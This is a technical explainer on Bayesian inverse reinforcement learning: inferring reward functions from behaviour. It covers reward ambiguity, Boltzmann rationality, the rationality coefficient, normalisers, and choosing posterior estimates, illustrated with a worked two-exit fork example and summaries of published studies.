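# Inferring reward functions from behaviour with Bayes' rule, and how the prior changes the answer

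## Rewards, trajectories and Bayes' rule

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. An observer uses a record of the agent's behaviour and a model of its environment to look for a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number that the agent is assumed to want more of. IRL is named after reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent receives rewards and learns how to behave to collect them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes IRL as the inverse of that problem, because it starts with behaviour and infers a reward function. Economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the two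 together.

In Bayesian IRL, the observer infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. The observer starts with prior beliefs about the reward function and updates them with the evidence.

### States, actions and values

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A trajectory is one observed sequence of states and actions. A trajectory given or used as an example to learn from is called a demonstration.

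The reward function, R, completes the model. Different papers define it on states alone, on pairs of a state and an action, or on transitions from one state to another. Most of what follows uses the set-up of Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which defines it on states alone. They chose this because an observer usually has little information about the value of particular actions, and a richer reward function would be more likely to overfit, that is, to fit accidents of the data. With N states, a reward function defined on states alone is a list of N numbers.

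An agent that cares about reward has to weigh reward now against reward later. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets the exchange rate. A trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on has the return

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. With γ = 0.5 it adds about 0.001, so a short-sighted agent has little incentive to move towards it.

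A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it names an action, or a probability for each action. To compare actions the agent needs their Q-values. The Q-value of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts optimally from then on. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

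The right-hand side is the reward of the current state plus γ times the expected Q-value of the best action in the next state s′, where T gives the probability of each s′. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an action leads for certain from a state with reward 0 to a state where the agent can stay and collect 1 at every step. Staying there forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the Q-value of the action is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it chooses an action with the highest Q-value there.

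Apart from R, the inputs to the Bellman equation describe either the environment or the agent's patience. Changing R changes the Q-values, and with them the actions that a sensible agent would take, which is why we can infer R from behaviour.

### The inverse problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. As Ramachandran and Amir report his definition, the task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. The sensory inputs matter because behaviour is hard to interpret without them. For example, a hiker who walks past a spring may not be thirsty, or may not have seen it.

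In an MDP the agent always sees which state it is in, so the record of states already covers its sensory inputs. The problem then consists of an MDP without its reward function, plus some evidence of the policy. This evidence is rarely the policy itself. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car that has to merge into congested motorway traffic and would do better if it could model the preferences of the driver already in the lane. Data sets of recorded traffic contain plenty of trajectories, but nobody has a table of what the driver would do in every contingency.

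Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version weakens the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. The agent must be trying to maximise its total reward, but it need not always find the best action. This excludes an agent that takes random actions in order to explore. They also assume that the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that it behaves the same way whenever it reaches a given state, so the observer is not watching it learn.

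### Why one reward function is not enough

Ramachandran and Amir use a small example to show the problem, with four states, s₀ to s₃, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The optimal policy is to take a₁ in every state. In s₁, taking a₁ leaves the agent in s₁ with probability 0.4 and moves it to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. Every other action has a deterministic outcome.

The policy keeps trying to return to s₁, and the paper identifies at least three reasonable kinds of reward function that could explain this. They describe agents with quite different goals. s₁ may have a high reward and the other states low ones. Or the high reward may be at s₂, and s₁ matters only because the agent has a chance of reaching s₂ from there. The same could be true of s₃.

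Observing this agent for longer would not obviously help, since the example already gives its action in every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note more generally, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. The problem also arises with agents that sometimes err. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes a set of compatible rewards under the Bayesian model of behaviour too.

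There is also a degenerate answer, a reward of zero in every state. Every Q-value is then zero, all actions tie for best, and any policy is optimal, so this reward fits any behaviour. A reward of 7 everywhere does too. If a more interesting reward function fits, so does the same function with every value doubled or a constant added to every state, because neither change alters which action is best.

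A large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used a heuristic to choose from this set, picking the reward function that separates the observed policy as far as possible from policies that do worse. The all-zero reward fails this test because every policy does equally well under it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed.

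A heuristic of this sort picks one reward even though the behaviour is consistent with others. An observer who reports that the four-state agent wants s₁ has dropped s₂ and s₃ without saying so. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that IRL methods differ mainly in how they state a preference among the rewards that fit. The Bayesian approach makes that preference explicit as a prior and keeps the other rewards under consideration.

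### Bayes' rule over reward functions

Write D for the demonstrations and R for a candidate reward function. Bayes' rule is then

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

which is also how *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it. The last term, P(D), is the same for every candidate, so it has no say in how candidates compare. Many authors drop it, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does, and write

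P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

The prior, P(R), is the probability the observer assigns to R before seeing the agent act. It can reflect what the observer already knows. For example, someone watching a traveller look for a destination may expect that most places have little reward and a few have a great deal.

The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability that an agent with reward function R would have behaved as this one did. To calculate it, the observer also needs a rationality model, which is an assumption about how reliably agents pick the better option. The common choice makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its Q-value. Under such a model, an agent with the all-zero reward has no reason to favour any action, so every available action has the same probability. The all-zero reward remains possible, but it becomes less probable relative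 to any reward function under which the observed actions were more likely.

P(R | D) is the posterior, the observer's belief about R after seeing the demonstrations. Dividing by P(D), the likelihood averaged over the prior, makes the posterior probabilities sum to 1. The same rule applies when rewards can take any value in a range, except that the prior and posterior are densities and an integral replaces the sum.

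It helps to compare two candidates directly. Divide the rule for R₁ by the rule for R₂, and P(D) cancels:

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more probable the behaviour is under R₁ than under the other candidate. If both candidates make the behaviour equally probable, the middle ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. More data of the same kind multiplies the odds by 1 again. Behaviour changes the odds between two rewards only when it is more probable under one than the other, so Bayes' rule does not remove the ambiguity of the four-state example.

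The approach also has practical advantages. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the demonstrations can be partial, or even unconnected state–action pairs, and that the demonstrator can be suboptimal. Ramachandran and Amir note that the observer can include outside information through the prior and use evidence from several experts. However, someone has to choose the prior. A reward function with prior probability zero keeps posterior probability zero whatever the agent does, so the observer cannot infer the true reward function if the prior excludes it.

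### Learning the reward and learning to act

People solve the inverse problem for two different reasons, and what counts as a good answer depends on which reason it is.

The goal of reward learning is to estimate the reward function itself. A biologist, for example, may want a model of what an animal values. Ramachandran and Amir mention poker programs, which could play better against imperfect humans with a model of how an opponent values money or likes certain hands. The estimate is good if it is close to the true reward function.

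In apprenticeship learning, the observer wants to act as the demonstrator would wish, and the reward function is a means to that end. In one well-known case from Arora and Doshi's survey, researchers used recorded data to infer an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used the resulting reward function to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. The distance between the estimated and true reward functions is a poor measure for this purpose, because reward functions with very different values can lead to the same actions, while those that agree nearly everywhere can lead to quite different ones. Arora and Doshi prefer to measure how much value the learned policy loses relative to the demonstrator's under the true reward function. This loss can be zero even if the two policies differ, provided both are optimal, but computing it requires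 already knowing the true reward function.

An apprentice could also skip the reward function and copy the policy. The standard argument against copying is that a reward function transfers better to new environments. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, observe that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies and the apprentice can use it to compute a new policy.

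The argument is sound, but it assumes that the apprentice has inferred the right reward function, or at least one that is right where the new environment differs from the old. In the four-state agent's original environment, an apprentice can take a₁ everywhere without knowing which state carries the reward. If a safe road straight to s₂ is added, an apprentice who believes the reward is in s₂ should take it, but one who believes the reward is in s₃ has no reason to. The apprentice can therefore ignore the ambiguity only while the environment stays the same, and the reason for inferring a reward function was that the environment might change.

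### The fork

The four-state example shows the ambiguity, but its arithmetic is awkward because every candidate reward function is a list of four numbers and every Q-value depends on all four. The calculations will use a smaller example.

An agent stands at a fork with two exits, A and B. It takes one of them and the episode ends. Each trajectory is therefore a single choice, and the only record the observer gets is a letter. Exit B is worth 0.5, and the observer knows this. Exit A is worth θ, which the observer does not know. The candidates are

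θ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9

and each value of θ is one complete reward function. The agent itself knows what both exits are worth to it.

Here the agent is rewarded for its choice of exit, and the episode then ends. The future-value term in the Bellman equation is therefore zero, and the discount factor has no effect. The Q-value of taking A is θ, and the Q-value of taking B is 0.5. The transitions are deterministic, so an agent that chooses A always leaves by A.

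If both exits had unknown values, the agent's choices would be evidence only about the difference between them, because adding the same amount to both would leave A exactly as attractive relative to B. Fixing B's value at 0.5 is convenient because the observer can then treat evidence about the difference as evidence about θ.

The five candidate values for exit A are spaced evenly around 0.5, where the two exits tie. Exit A is better at 0.7 and 0.9 and worse at 0.1 and 0.3. The list is also crude, because if A were really worth 0.6, the observer could only divide their belief among the five listed values, however long they watched.

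The observer sees the agent take an exit one or more times and wants to know whether the agent values A more than B. The observer uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that it does, which is the sum of the posterior probabilities of θ = 0.7 and θ = 0.9.

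## How a rationality model turns a reward into a probability of behaviour

To update on a choice of exit A, the observer needs the likelihood of that choice under each candidate θ. If the observer assumed that agents never make mistakes, this likelihood would be 1 whenever A is better and 0 whenever it is worse. A single choice of A would then permanently rule out θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.3, so one mistake by the agent could rule out the true θ. The usual rationality model avoids this by giving every option some probability and better options a higher probability.

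### The exponential rule

The rule comes from mathematical psychology. In Luce's axiom of choice, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe it, each option has a positive desirability, and the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total. If desirability is the exponential of β times the option's value, the rule becomes

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / Σ exp(β × value)

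where the sum runs over all the options. This function is called the softmax, and an agent that chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. The sum is the normaliser, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β is a number from 0 upwards. At 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability.

The ratio of the probabilities of two options is exp(β × the difference in their values), so for a given β, only differences in value affect it. At β = 5, an option that is better by 0.2 is 2.7 times as probable, whether the two values are 0.5 and 0.3 or 100.5 and 100.3.

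For the fork, the rule gives

P(A | θ) = exp(βθ) / (exp(βθ) + exp(0.5β))

and the table shows the result for three values of β. Its last column is the mean of θ after the observer sees one choice of A, starting from a uniform prior.

| β | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.9 | Mean of θ after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.599 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.659 |
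| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 0.737 |

The prior mean was 0.5. The same single choice shifts the mean only slightly if the observer thinks the agent is erratic, but a long way if the observer thinks the agent is reliable. No value of β takes the mean past 0.74, because even a perfectly reliable agent that takes A reveals only that A is no worse than B, which leaves 0.7 and 0.9 equally probable.

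### One step at a time, or the whole trajectory at once

Most trajectories have more than one step, and researchers extend the rule to them in two ways.

Ramachandran and Amir apply it to each action separately. In state s, an agent with reward function R takes action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

where the Q-values are the optimal ones under R. (They write α for β.) The likelihood of a trajectory is the product of these probabilities over its steps. Their assumption of a stationary policy is what allows the multiplication: once we know R and the current state, the agent's earlier choices carry no further information about the next one. The product would be wrong for an agent that avoided repeating itself.

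The environment also affects which states appear in the record. This does not change the inference, because the transition probabilities are the same for every candidate reward function and so cancel in Bayes' rule, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) show in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*.

The alternative is to apply the exponential rule to whole trajectories. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a distribution of this kind, normalised over entire sequences of decisions. Write R(τ) for the total reward along a trajectory τ. Then

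P(τ | R) = exp(βR(τ)) / Z(R)

and the normaliser Z(R) is the sum of exp(βR(τ′)) over every trajectory τ′ the agent could have produced, or an integral if the trajectories form a continuum. Here the agent behaves as if it picked a complete plan from a menu of all possible plans.

In the fork, the two forms agree because each trajectory is a single action. They can disagree when trajectories have two or more steps. Suppose an agent can turn left to an end point worth 1, or turn right and then choose between two end points that are also worth 1. The optimal Q-values of left and right are both 1, so the per-action form gives left a probability of 1/2 and each end point on the right 1/4. The trajectory form compares three equally good trajectories and gives each a probability of 1/3.

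A change in the definition of value removes this disagreement. Replace the value of the best action in a state with the "soft" value

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

which is somewhat higher than the best Q-value, and more so when a state offers several good options. The action probabilities are then exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). If each action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward at step t plus V(sₜ₊₁). Multiply the probabilities along the trajectory, and the V of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the total reward and the soft value of the starting state survive:

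exp(βR(τ)) / exp(βV(s₀))

This is the trajectory form, with exp(βV(s₀)) as the normaliser. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the corresponding result for a discounted version of the likelihood. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes that the two models are identical when the dynamics are deterministic. In the example, the soft value of the right-hand junction is 1 + (log 2)/β, so turning right is twice as probable as turning left.

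The per-action and trajectory forms also disagree when outcomes are random. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives a version of the trajectory form in which the environment's random dynamics also influence the probability of a trajectory. The usual way to include them is to multiply exp(βR(τ)) by the transition probabilities along τ. Consider an agent that can take 0.5 for certain or toss a fair coin for 1 or nothing. Both actions have an expected reward of 0.5, so the per-action form makes them equally probable. With β = 5, the trajectory form gives the gamble a probability of 0.86, as if the agent could partly choose how the coin lands. This happens because the winning toss has a high total reward, which the exponential turns into a much larger weight.

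*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the fix, called maximum causal entropy, which requires each action to be independent of states that have not happened yet. Without this requirement, the fitted policies can favour parts of the environment just because they are unpredictable. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, model demonstrations action by action for the same reason, since a person facing random dynamics cannot choose a specific trajectory in advance. This seems right to the extent that chance matters in the task, but the trajectory form loses nothing when the dynamics are deterministic, as with a robot arm that always goes where its motors send it.

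### The trouble with near-duplicates

In the example with three end points, it is not obvious whether the chance of turning left should be 1/2 or 1/3. If the two end points on the right are different restaurants, 1/3 is reasonable. If they are two chairs at the same table, it is hard to see why the second chair should make anyone less likely to turn left.

Bobu and colleagues object to the trajectory form because Luce's axiom was meant for distinct options, whereas trajectories lie in a continuous space and most have close neighbours. Every neighbour adds a term to the normaliser, so the probability of a trajectory depends on how crowded its part of the space is, as well as on its reward. The per-action form has the same problem whenever similar actions are available in one state.

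The crowding also distorts what an observer infers. Suppose exit A of the fork has two equally good doors that lead to the same place, and the observer counts them as separate options. A choice of A then raises the mean of θ to only 0.621 instead of 0.659, and a choice of B lowers it to 0.305 instead of 0.341. The observer learns too little from behaviour in a crowded region and too much from behaviour in a sparse one.

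The reply in *LESS is More* is to divide each trajectory's exponential by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are:

P(τ | R) ∝ exp(βR(τ)) / (total similarity of τ to all trajectories)

Similarity depends on features, which are measured properties of a trajectory such as its length or its distance from an obstacle. If two trajectories have identical features and nothing else resembles them, they split the probability that one of them would have alone. Splitting the probability this way between the two doors to exit A restores the original answers.

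To test which rule people follow, the researchers recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Some participants chose between one good route on the left of an obstacle and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. The others saw the same picture with two more routes on the right, equally long and similar to the first. The Boltzmann model, which counts the extra routes in full, predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, while the similarity-weighted model, LESS, predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, significantly different from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

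The result is good evidence against counting every route in full, but weaker evidence that LESS is exactly right, because only 37 people saw the larger set of routes and the task was a single choice on a small grid. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

Whether LESS improves inference depends on how the demonstrator behaves. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each type of demonstrator, inference was better when the observer used the model that had generated the data, whether that was LESS or Boltzmann. Twelve people also guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. An observer cannot add up every possible arm movement, so the researchers estimated the normaliser from a random sample of trajectories. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, with one demonstration at a time, the LESS posteriors varied less from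 sample to sample than the Boltzmann posteriors when the samples held 10 to 100 trajectories, but not when they held 300. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the LESS posteriors were less consistent than the Boltzmann ones. They suspect that demonstrations from sparse regions dominate the Boltzmann posterior and keep it steady, though a steady posterior is not necessarily accurate.

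### β and the units of reward

The rule depends on β and the rewards only through their product. If we double β and halve every reward, every Q-value also halves, and the probabilities don't change. Makino and Takeuchi (2012) note in a footnote to *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* that an unknown β is equivalent to a known β with an unknown reward scale.

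We therefore can't interpret a value such as β = 5 without knowing the units of reward. In the fork, an agent with β = 5 takes the better exit 88% of the time when the exits' rewards differ by 0.4. In the robot tasks in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023), simulated people with β below 5 acted almost completely at random.

This also qualifies our earlier point about degenerate answers. Doubling every reward never changes which action is best, but if β is fixed, it changes how reliably the agent picks that action. A Boltzmann observer with a fixed β can therefore learn something about the size of the rewards from how often the agent errs, though the accuracy of that estimate depends on the assumed β.

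When β is also unknown, choices at the fork cannot determine θ and β separately, because the probability of taking A depends only on β multiplied by the difference in reward between A and B. If B is known to be worth 0.5, an agent with θ = 0.9 and β = 5 takes A with probability 0.881, and so does an agent with θ = 0.7 and β = 10. An observer could not tell these two agents apart from any number of visits to the fork. To separate them, the observer needs other evidence about β or a prior that favours one combination over the other.

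### Setting β or inferring it

The observer can also get evidence about β from a choice whose values are already known. If the same agent also visits a fork with exits worth 0.9 and 0.5 and takes the better one 88% of the time, β must be about 5.

Ghosal and colleagues used this sort of calibration to test how much a good estimate of β matters. They note that earlier work often omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1, or uses one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Their simulated humans gave feedback in grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. The feedback was demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot at a chosen moment. To fit β, the researchers gave a simulated human four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They then used five more pieces to infer an unknown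 reward function from 1,000 candidates, few enough for exact Bayesian inference.

One experiment compared an observer using the fitted β with one using the default of 1 and one using the true β. The score was regret, the reward lost by acting on the mean of the posterior instead of the true reward function. When the simulated humans were very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default and about as well as the true value. Fitting β also helped with some, but not all, systematic human biases.

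Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. An observer who assumes the agent almost never errs treats a mistake as strong evidence of what the agent values. In the fork, suppose A is really worth 0.3 and the agent takes it by mistake. The observer gave the true value a prior probability of 0.2. After the observer sees the choice, that probability falls to 0.18 if the observer assumes β = 1, to 0.11 at β = 5 and to 0.007 at β = 20.

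The paper also offers a proof that underestimating β is safe when the person is perfectly rational, but the proof relies on the overly strong claim that the true reward function then has the highest likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. An agent who values A at 0.7 and never errs always takes A, yet at every positive finite β, the candidate value 0.9 makes that choice more probable than 0.7 does. In the fork, a correct choice still shifts belief towards the correct side of 0.5, even when the assumed β is far too low. This weaker claim is enough to support the paper's advice to err on the low side.

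β also affects which questions are worth asking. A demonstration is a choice from a vast set, so a highly rational person conveys a great deal with it. An erratic person may land on one of the many trajectories that reveal little, and a comparison between two well-chosen trajectories is then more informative. In a study with seven people, the researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard to give by adding slippery controls. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers fitted β on four of these functions before inferring the fifth. The fitted β improved inference from demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

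Seven people is a small sample. A more basic limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that calibration requires giving someone a reward function and trusting them to pursue it. That may work for people told to reach the green square, but nobody can assign a reward function to a driver in recorded traffic.

The alternative is to treat β as a second unknown and infer it together with the reward function. Bayes' rule needs no alteration:

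P(R, β | D) ∝ P(D | R, β) P(R, β)

The observer can sum the joint posterior over all values of β to get a posterior over rewards alone. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did this with a Gamma prior on β, which covers all positive numbers and favours small ones under the parameters they chose. Their rewards lay between 0 and 1, which set the scale.

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, interpret β as expertise. Their parameter is a temperature, the inverse of the β used here, so experts have low values. They considered six levels of expertise and gave all candidate reward weights the same total size, again to fix the scale. In 300 simulated cases with 20 trajectories each, they compared inferring expertise and reward jointly with assuming a wrong level of expertise. Joint inference recovered preferences closer to the true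 ones at every level of expertise, though it was less accurate for novices. It also had difficulty distinguishing the two least expert levels, and its results improved with 40 trajectories.

The setup of the comparison favoured joint inference, because the researchers took the wrong rationality level from a different expertise group, such as treating an expert as a novice, and always included the true answer among the candidates. Still, joint inference adds little work when there are few candidates, so an observer with no basis for choosing β has little reason to assume a value for it.

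### Leaving out the normaliser

The normaliser is easy to mistake for a constant. It is constant across the behaviours the agent could have shown, but it usually changes with the reward function. In the fork it is

Z(θ) = exp(βθ) + exp(0.5β)

which at β = 5 is about 13.8 for θ = 0.1 and 102.2 for θ = 0.9. A high value of θ makes A more attractive, and it also enlarges the total against which A competes.

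Ramachandran and Amir include normalisers when they introduce their likelihood. Their posterior, however, is

P(R | D) ∝ exp(β Σᵢ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) P(R)

with everything else absorbed into one constant. They reason that their algorithm needs only the ratio of the posterior at two reward functions, so the constant cancels. P(D) does cancel in that ratio. The normaliser of the likelihood does not, because it differs between the two reward functions. The proof that their algorithm runs efficiently also uses only the exponential term. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the term an ad hoc choice and "probably the weakest point in this approach".

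In the fork, dropping the normaliser gives each candidate the weight exp(βθ) after a choice of A. The mean of θ then rises to 0.790 instead of 0.659, which is too high even if the agent is perfectly reliable, since the mean would then be 0.74. After a choice of B, every candidate has the same weight, exp(0.5β), because B is worth 0.5 whatever θ is. The observer therefore learns nothing from B, and the uniform prior would stay uniform even after a hundred choices of it, although a single one should lower the mean to 0.341.

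The same mistake favours larger rewards in general. If γ = 0.9, adding 0.1 to the reward of every state raises every Q-value by 1. This changes neither the agent's behaviour nor a normalised likelihood. Without the normaliser, though, ten observed actions at β = 1 multiply the weight of the larger reward function by exp(10), about 22,000. Only the prior's upper limit on rewards then keeps the posterior from favouring ever larger ones.

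Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis normalised the likelihood and compared their method with their own version of the 2007 method in randomly generated environments and mazes. Policies based on their inferred rewards outperformed the demonstrator, while those from the 2007 method generally did not. The comparison does not isolate the normaliser's effect, since they also inferred β and used a different prior. They attributed the older method's poor results to a restrictive prior.

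Hoegerman and Losey isolate the problem more cleanly. Their observer is a robot that learns from whole trajectories with deterministic dynamics, so Z is an integral over every movement a person could have demonstrated. The robot can ignore Z when it is the same for every candidate reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has length 1, they argue that this happens only if the possible feature values form a sphere centred on zero. That condition is slightly too strict, because a solid ball with trajectories spread evenly through it would also work. Practical tasks rarely have such symmetry, since features like height above a table or distance travelled do not balance around zero.

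In the paper's example, a robot learns whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. The two candidate reward functions happen to use different ranges of numbers. The worst angle under the "vertical" candidate scores about −1.6, and the best angle under the "horizontal" candidate scores −5. A robot that ignores the normaliser therefore prefers the vertical candidate for any demonstration, and becomes certain of that candidate as β grows, even when the person holds the cup horizontally.

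There are two common ways to approximate Z instead. The sampling approach draws trajectories at random and averages exp(βR(τ)) over them. As the sample grows, this average approaches Z up to a factor that is the same for every reward function, so the observer can use it in place of Z. The observer must know which trajectories are possible, and a small sample may miss the best ones. In the fork, a sample containing only B would give the same value for every θ, which is no better than ignoring Z.

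The maximum approach replaces Z with its largest term, the exponential of the best trajectory's reward. Hoegerman and Losey prove that the error vanishes as β goes to infinity, because the best trajectory's term then dominates Z. In their cup example, sampling was more accurate than the maximum approach at low β and less accurate at high β.

The proof assumes that each candidate reward function has a single best trajectory, which is false for the fork at θ = 0.5. The two exits tie there, so the true normaliser is twice its largest term however large β becomes. After a choice of A, the maximum approximation gives a mean of 0.635 at β = 5, where the correct value is 0.659. The error is larger at β = 20, where the approximation gives 0.698 instead of 0.737. Ties between routes are common in grid worlds, so an observer who uses this approximation there should check for them.

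Hoegerman and Losey tested the methods in three simulated robot tasks: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. In each task, 100 simulated humans had randomly chosen reward weights and gave three independent demonstrations. The researchers ran the tests with noisy humans (β = 5) and consistent ones (β = 25), and measured the distance between the true weights and the robot's mean estimate. Ignoring the normaliser gave the largest errors in every task and at both levels of β. Their own method, a sampler called Double Metropolis–Hastings that cancels the normaliser instead of estimating it, always gave the smallest. In the box task with noisy humans, it was significantly more accurate than sampling, the maximum approach and ignoring the normaliser.

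The simulated humans chose their demonstrations from the same Boltzmann model that the robots assumed, so these results test the calculation, not whether people behave that way. They are persuasive evidence about the calculation, and they agree with the fork example. A separate study with ten real users, who corrected a robot's movements by hand, also favoured the new sampler. Where the options are few enough to list, as at the fork, the observer can add up the terms of Z exactly, without these approximations.

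## The posterior from one trajectory and how to use it

The observer gives each of the five candidate values of exit A a prior probability of 0.2. The agent, whose β is 5, takes exit A at the fork. To get the posterior, the observer multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of that choice under the corresponding value, then divides by the sum of these products.

| θ | Prior | Likelihood of A | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
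|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.269 | 0.054 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.731 | 0.146 | 0.292 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.881 | 0.176 | 0.352 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.500 | 1 |

The fourth column sums to P(D), the probability the observer gave to a choice of A before seeing it. The probability that the agent values A more than B has risen from 0.4 to 0.64, and the probability that it values A less has fallen from 0.4 to 0.16. The probability of a tie has not changed, because an indifferent agent chooses A half the time and P(D) is also one half.

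One choice leaves a lot of uncertainty. The standard deviation of θ has only fallen from 0.28 to 0.23.

### Mean, median and MAP

The observer has three obvious choices for a single estimate of θ. The posterior mean is 0.659. The median is 0.7, where the cumulative probability passes one half. The MAP estimate, the candidate with the highest posterior probability, is 0.9. Each is the best estimate under a different loss function, which is a rule for how heavily to penalise an error.

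| Estimate | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Probability of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.659 (mean) | 0.055 | 0.194 | 1 |
| 0.7 (median) | 0.056 | 0.182 | 0.708 |
| 0.9 (MAP) | 0.113 | 0.241 | 0.648 |

The mean minimises expected squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. The median minimises expected absolute error. The MAP estimate minimises the probability of being wrong, so it suits an observer for whom a small error is as bad as a large one. Ramachandran and Amir present the mean and median results as standard for reward learning. When the reward function covers many states, the observer takes the mean or median separately in each state.

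The MAP estimate of 0.9 is the largest value on the list. Under a uniform prior, the MAP estimate is whichever candidate makes the data most probable, and a single choice of A is always most probable under the largest θ. If the observer had included 2 as a candidate, the MAP estimate would have been 2. Other priors give different estimates, and some leave the MAP estimate undefined.

### Why an apprentice should plan with the mean

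An apprentice needs a policy, so the error in a reward estimate is measured by the value that the resulting policy loses. Ramachandran and Amir's Theorem 3 shows that the optimal policy for the mean reward function under the posterior minimises the expected loss. This avoids calculating each policy's loss under every possible reward function and averaging the results, which would be very slow.

The proof is short. Fix a policy π and a starting state s. Let w(s, s′) be the expected number of visits to state s′, counting a visit after t steps as γᵗ. These numbers depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function. The value of the policy is then

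V^π(s, R) = Σₛ′ w(s, s′) R(s′)

which is linear in R. Now average both sides over the posterior. The weights w are the same for every R, so only the rewards need averaging:

E[V^π(s, R)] = Σₛ′ w(s, s′) E[R(s′)] = V^π(s, E[R])

A policy's average value over all the reward functions is therefore its value under the average reward function, so the optimal policy for the average reward function has the highest average value. Policy loss is the value of the best policy for R minus the value of π. The apprentice's choice of π doesn't affect the first term, so maximising average value also minimises average loss.

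In the fork, A is worth 0.659 on average and B is worth 0.5, so the apprentice should take A. Its expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.199 for taking B. It would also choose A if it used the median or the MAP estimate instead of the mean. But suppose the apprentice also has an exit C, which it knows to be worth 0.8. The mean and median for A are both below 0.8, so an apprentice using either would take C. An apprentice using the MAP estimate of 0.9 would take A and lose 0.141 on average compared with taking C.

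The theorem applies to a single environment, because the visit counts w depend on the transition probabilities. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explicitly states the result for a given transition function. In a new environment, the apprentice has to plan again.

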